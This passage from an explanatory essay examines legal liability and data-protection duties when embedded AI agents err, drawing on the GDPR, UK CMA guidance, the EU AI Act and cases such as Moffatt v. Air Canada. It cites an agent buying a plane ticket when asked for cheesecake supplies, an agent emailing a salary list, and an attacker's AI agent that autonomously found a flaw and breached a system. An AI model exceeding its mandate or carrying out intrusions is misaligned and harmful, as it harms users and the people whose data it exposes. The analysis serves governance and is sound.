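*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023), an early set of proposals from OpenAI, describes a case in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the firm that deployed the agent, the user and even the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others.

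"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and that the rules should reduce harm as efficiently as possible. By that standard, the vendor should bear most of the €270. The vendor can protect every customer by writing one automatic check that compares each claim with the card payment, whereas the customers would have to check thousands of claims by hand. The argument is weaker if the vendor offered the automatic check and the customer switched it off.

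The user is the least responsible for the agent's error, even though they were the last person who could have caught it. The Spanish data-protection authority, the AEPD, warns against blaming the supervisor for faults in a system's design. In its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), users and supervisors have clearly assigned but limited responsibility, which can't replace the organisation's own diligence. This seems right because people quickly stop reading approval requests.

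### What a business owes the people it deals with

If the agent harms someone outside the company, that person usually doesn't have to work out which of the four parties was at fault. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), states that a business is responsible for an agent's acts in the same way as for an employee's, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

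One of the CMA's examples is an agent that handles refunds. The business should design it around customers' legal rights and its own returns policy, have someone with suitable experience review its decisions regularly, and fix it quickly if it overlooks, say, an extended returns period. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law behind it is. That law covers dealings with consumers, so it applies more directly to an agent in a shop's app than to one that files an employee's expenses.

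A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a passenger that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning should apply at least as strongly to an agent that acts.

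*Mobley v. Workday* suggests that a vendor, as well as its customers, may face claims over its software. In that case, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminated, and the software isn't an embedded agent.

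### What a contract can shift

The contract between the customer and the vendor mostly decides which of them pays. Two kinds of clause common in business software contracts matter a lot.

One type of contract clause makes the customer responsible for all activity under its accounts. Lawyers wrote such clauses with people in mind, but an agent that acts through a user's session files claims under that user's login. Unless the contract treats the agent's actions separately, the vendor could argue that the €1,520 claim the agent filed was the customer's own act. To dispute this, the customer would need a log that distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's.

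Contracts can also limit the vendor's liability, often to about a year's fees. Suppose a customer pays €10,000 a year and a faulty update overpays 800 claims by €270 each. The customer loses €216,000 and can recover less than 5% of it under such a cap. Vendors can reasonably argue for some limit, because one fault can affect every customer at once and could bankrupt a small firm. But a low cap also gives the vendor, which is best placed to prevent the fault, less reason to do so. A customer with any bargaining power should ask for a higher cap on losses the agent causes by acting on its own.

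The vendor has the same problem with its model provider. If a model update caused the error, the vendor may owe its customers more than it can recover from the provider.

### Who decides why the data is processed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, assigns responsibility more clearly than most contracts do. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

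For the Lisbon claim, the employer is normally the controller, because it decides to collect claims in order to reimburse its staff. The vendor is its processor, and the model provider is the vendor's subprocessor. The AEPD's guide supports this division. If another firm supplies the whole agent as a service and the agent handles personal data for the controller's purpose, that firm is a processor. But if the agent contacts an independent business, such as a car rental company to fetch an employee's bill, that business is a controller in its own right.

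A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. So a vendor that keeps screenshots of claims to train its models takes on duties it didn't have when it was only filing the claims.

The employer has to document these data flows, identify every firm in the chain, and tell people about new recipients. The AEPD says that if an outside AI service receives personal data, both the agent's users and the people the data describes must be told. In the expenses product, that includes Marta, whose hospital taxis appeared in her manager's screenshot.

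The ICO, which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". The report also listed unclear roles along the supply chain among the new risks. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying in October that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

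### What counts as necessary data

Under the GDPR, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. An agent could get the same answer by downloading the list, which exposes every other guest, or by asking the organiser about that one person. The legal duty is the same whether a person or an agent does the checking.

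The AEPD's guide says that the use of an AI agent "is not a purpose in itself". This is a good answer to the vendor, who might argue that its agent needs whatever is on the screen because it works from screenshots. The purpose is to claim a train fare, and a blank claim form is enough for that. The guide also treats letting an agent view the screen and control the cursor as an indirect way of granting it the user's privileges, so a company should decide on this as carefully as it would on sharing a password.

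Marta's claim raises a further problem because health information is a special category of data under the GDPR, and an organisation may process it only under specific exceptions. Taxis to a hospital may not reveal a diagnosis, but they could easily reveal that she was ill. The employer might have a valid reason to read the claim when deciding whether to reimburse her, but it would struggle to find one for capturing the claim while somebody else files a train fare.

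The action log must also be limited to what is necessary, because it too contains personal data. The AEPD notes that employees could request access to records of their own prompts. The vendor therefore has to set a retention period and be able to find one person's entries. It could keep the old and new values of each changed field for as long as corrections are likely, and delete screenshots within days.

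The British rules on these points are still developing. The ICO's *Next steps* describes the January report as early thinking that organisations shouldn't read as guidance. In October the ICO published a call for evidence that sets out its current reading of the law on six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the document isn't binding, but that the answers will inform a statutory code, which the ICO takes into account when it enforces the law.

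The ICO's questions show what it may later expect. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they cover separation between sessions, logs that reveal tampering, and six-part agent identifiers. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November, still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### Decisions the agent makes alone

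Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Filing a claim at the user's request is unlikely to qualify. Rejecting claims is more likely to, depending on the effect. Refusing a €12 taxi fare probably has too small an effect, but marking an employee as a suspected fraudster could affect their job.

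The AEPD asks whether the decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a prolonged effect, or exclude or discriminate against them. If Article 22 applies, the employer needs one of the permitted grounds, as well as safeguards such as human review. Human review is a poor safeguard if the reviewer approves decisions without thinking about them.

Actions outside Article 22 can still do harm. The AEPD mentions an agent that sends information by email, and asks organisations to design for reversibility from the start. It treats Meta's Rule of Two as a minimum security threshold and says data protection requires more, including accurate input data.

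### When a company must report a breach

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. It can happen without an attacker. If the agent emails a salary list to a supplier, for example, the company has probably suffered a breach. Sending a screenshot to a contracted model provider, as the system is designed to do, probably isn't a breach, though it may still break the rule that companies use only the personal data they need.

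If a breach is likely to put people at risk, the controller has to report it within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it can justify a delay. Even regulators can find this hard. apd.cat's *On April 2, the AEPD learned of the leak* reports that the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, took more than five months in 2025 to report a leak of names, identity numbers and signatures from one of its own procedures.

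A processor has to tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay", which is a vaguer deadline than the controller's own 72 hours to report it. Those 72 hours generally start only when the controller learns of the breach, so a slow vendor can delay the reports of all its customers. Asana found its bug on 4 June 2025 and notified customers on 16 June. A customer can reduce this risk by writing a notification deadline, in hours, into the contract.

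### The breach reported in Spain

On 14 September 2026 the AEPD announced that, for the first time, an organisation had notified it of a data breach in which an AI agent did the work. That could suggest that a company's own agent had gone wrong, but this one belonged to an attacker. According to AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, it ran on a well-known language model and worked as follows:

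1. It searched generic files for weaknesses.
2. It logged in successfully.
3. Once inside, it looked for flaws in the application on its own.
4. It found one that let it change personal data and read invoices.

The AEPD did not name the model or the affected organisation. The account comes from the organisation's notification, which the AEPD had not yet analysed. The AEPD adds that the choice of model doesn't mean that anyone compromised the provider's systems or that the provider built the tool for attacks.

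The AEPD acknowledges that one case does not establish a trend. *Spain Logs Nearly 2,800 Personal Data Breach Notifications in 2025* (BABL AI, 2026) reports that Spain received 2,765 breach notifications in 2025. The case matters to vendors of embedded agents because an outsider's agent can now log in to their products and explore them at machine speed. It is not evidence of how often embedded agents misbehave.

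The AEPD wants organisations to cover AI-supported attacks explicitly in their risk analyses and to check whether procedures built for manual attacks are fast enough. The agency also places more weight on identities and credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*). A vendor that labels its own agent's requests can treat other machine-speed activity in a user's session as suspicious.

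### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use. A vendor that sells an embedded agent under its own name is normally the "provider" of an AI system, and the customer is its "deployer". The company that develops the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, including giving the vendor technical documentation.

An agent that files expense claims is probably not high-risk under the Act. Its vendor's main duty is then to ensure that people can tell they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The agent could become high-risk if the customer uses it to evaluate employees' performance or help decide on promotions and dismissals. Other high-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act makes exceptions for narrow procedural tasks, but not for systems that profile people.

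Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-trust it, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. An approval step that users routinely click through without reviewing the action would satisfy few of these requirements.

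The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment. Older compliance guides still give the original date, so a vendor should check its deadline in the current consolidated text.

### What the voluntary guidance agrees on

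Governments and companies have also published voluntary guidance. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Integrated Agents* (2025) is a short note on agents inside everyday software, especially ones that staff configure themselves. The table compares it with OpenAI's 2023 proposals and the AEPD's guide, which explains binding law but recommends many measures of its own.

| Subject | Shavit and colleagues | *Integrated Agents* | AEPD |
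|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | At least one person or company accountable for each uncompensated direct harm | Written approval from a manager or responsible officer | The controller, with limited duties for users and supervisors |
| Limits | Restricted actions, with approval for some | Simple, predictable tasks at first, and no critical decisions without human expertise | Lists of permitted services, and checks on what the agent passes to each tool |
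| Records | Activity that people can follow and trace to someone | An inventory of every agent and what it does, with audits | Traceability of the agent's operations |
| Testing | Check that the agent suits the task | Validate before using live data | Tests before release and continuous assessment |

The UK note is the most practical of the three for a customer's administrator. It warns that a change in the underlying system can alter an agent's behaviour. It also suggests that administrators may be right to forbid automatic reports to an email group, because the sender can't know who is in the group at any given time.

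Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. In the United States, the standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which includes work on agents' security and identity. Technical standards could help with questions that general principles can't settle, such as how a server should recognise which agent is acting and for whom.

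Neither OpenAI's proposals nor the UK note sets an acceptable error rate for an agent that moves money, or specifies how many successful tests justify letting it act alone. The UK note leaves policies to each organisation, which is reasonable given that it covers everything from meeting summaries to spreadsheets. But a vendor could follow all of its advice and still release an agent that gets one claim in fifty wrong.

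Shavit and colleagues also decline to say how companies that share a role should divide its responsibilities. That gap matters more now that a vendor may rent its agent from one firm, which rents a model from another. If the agent swaps two digits, the employee's company can probably claim the €270 from the vendor. How the firms behind the agent split that loss depends on contracts the company may never see.
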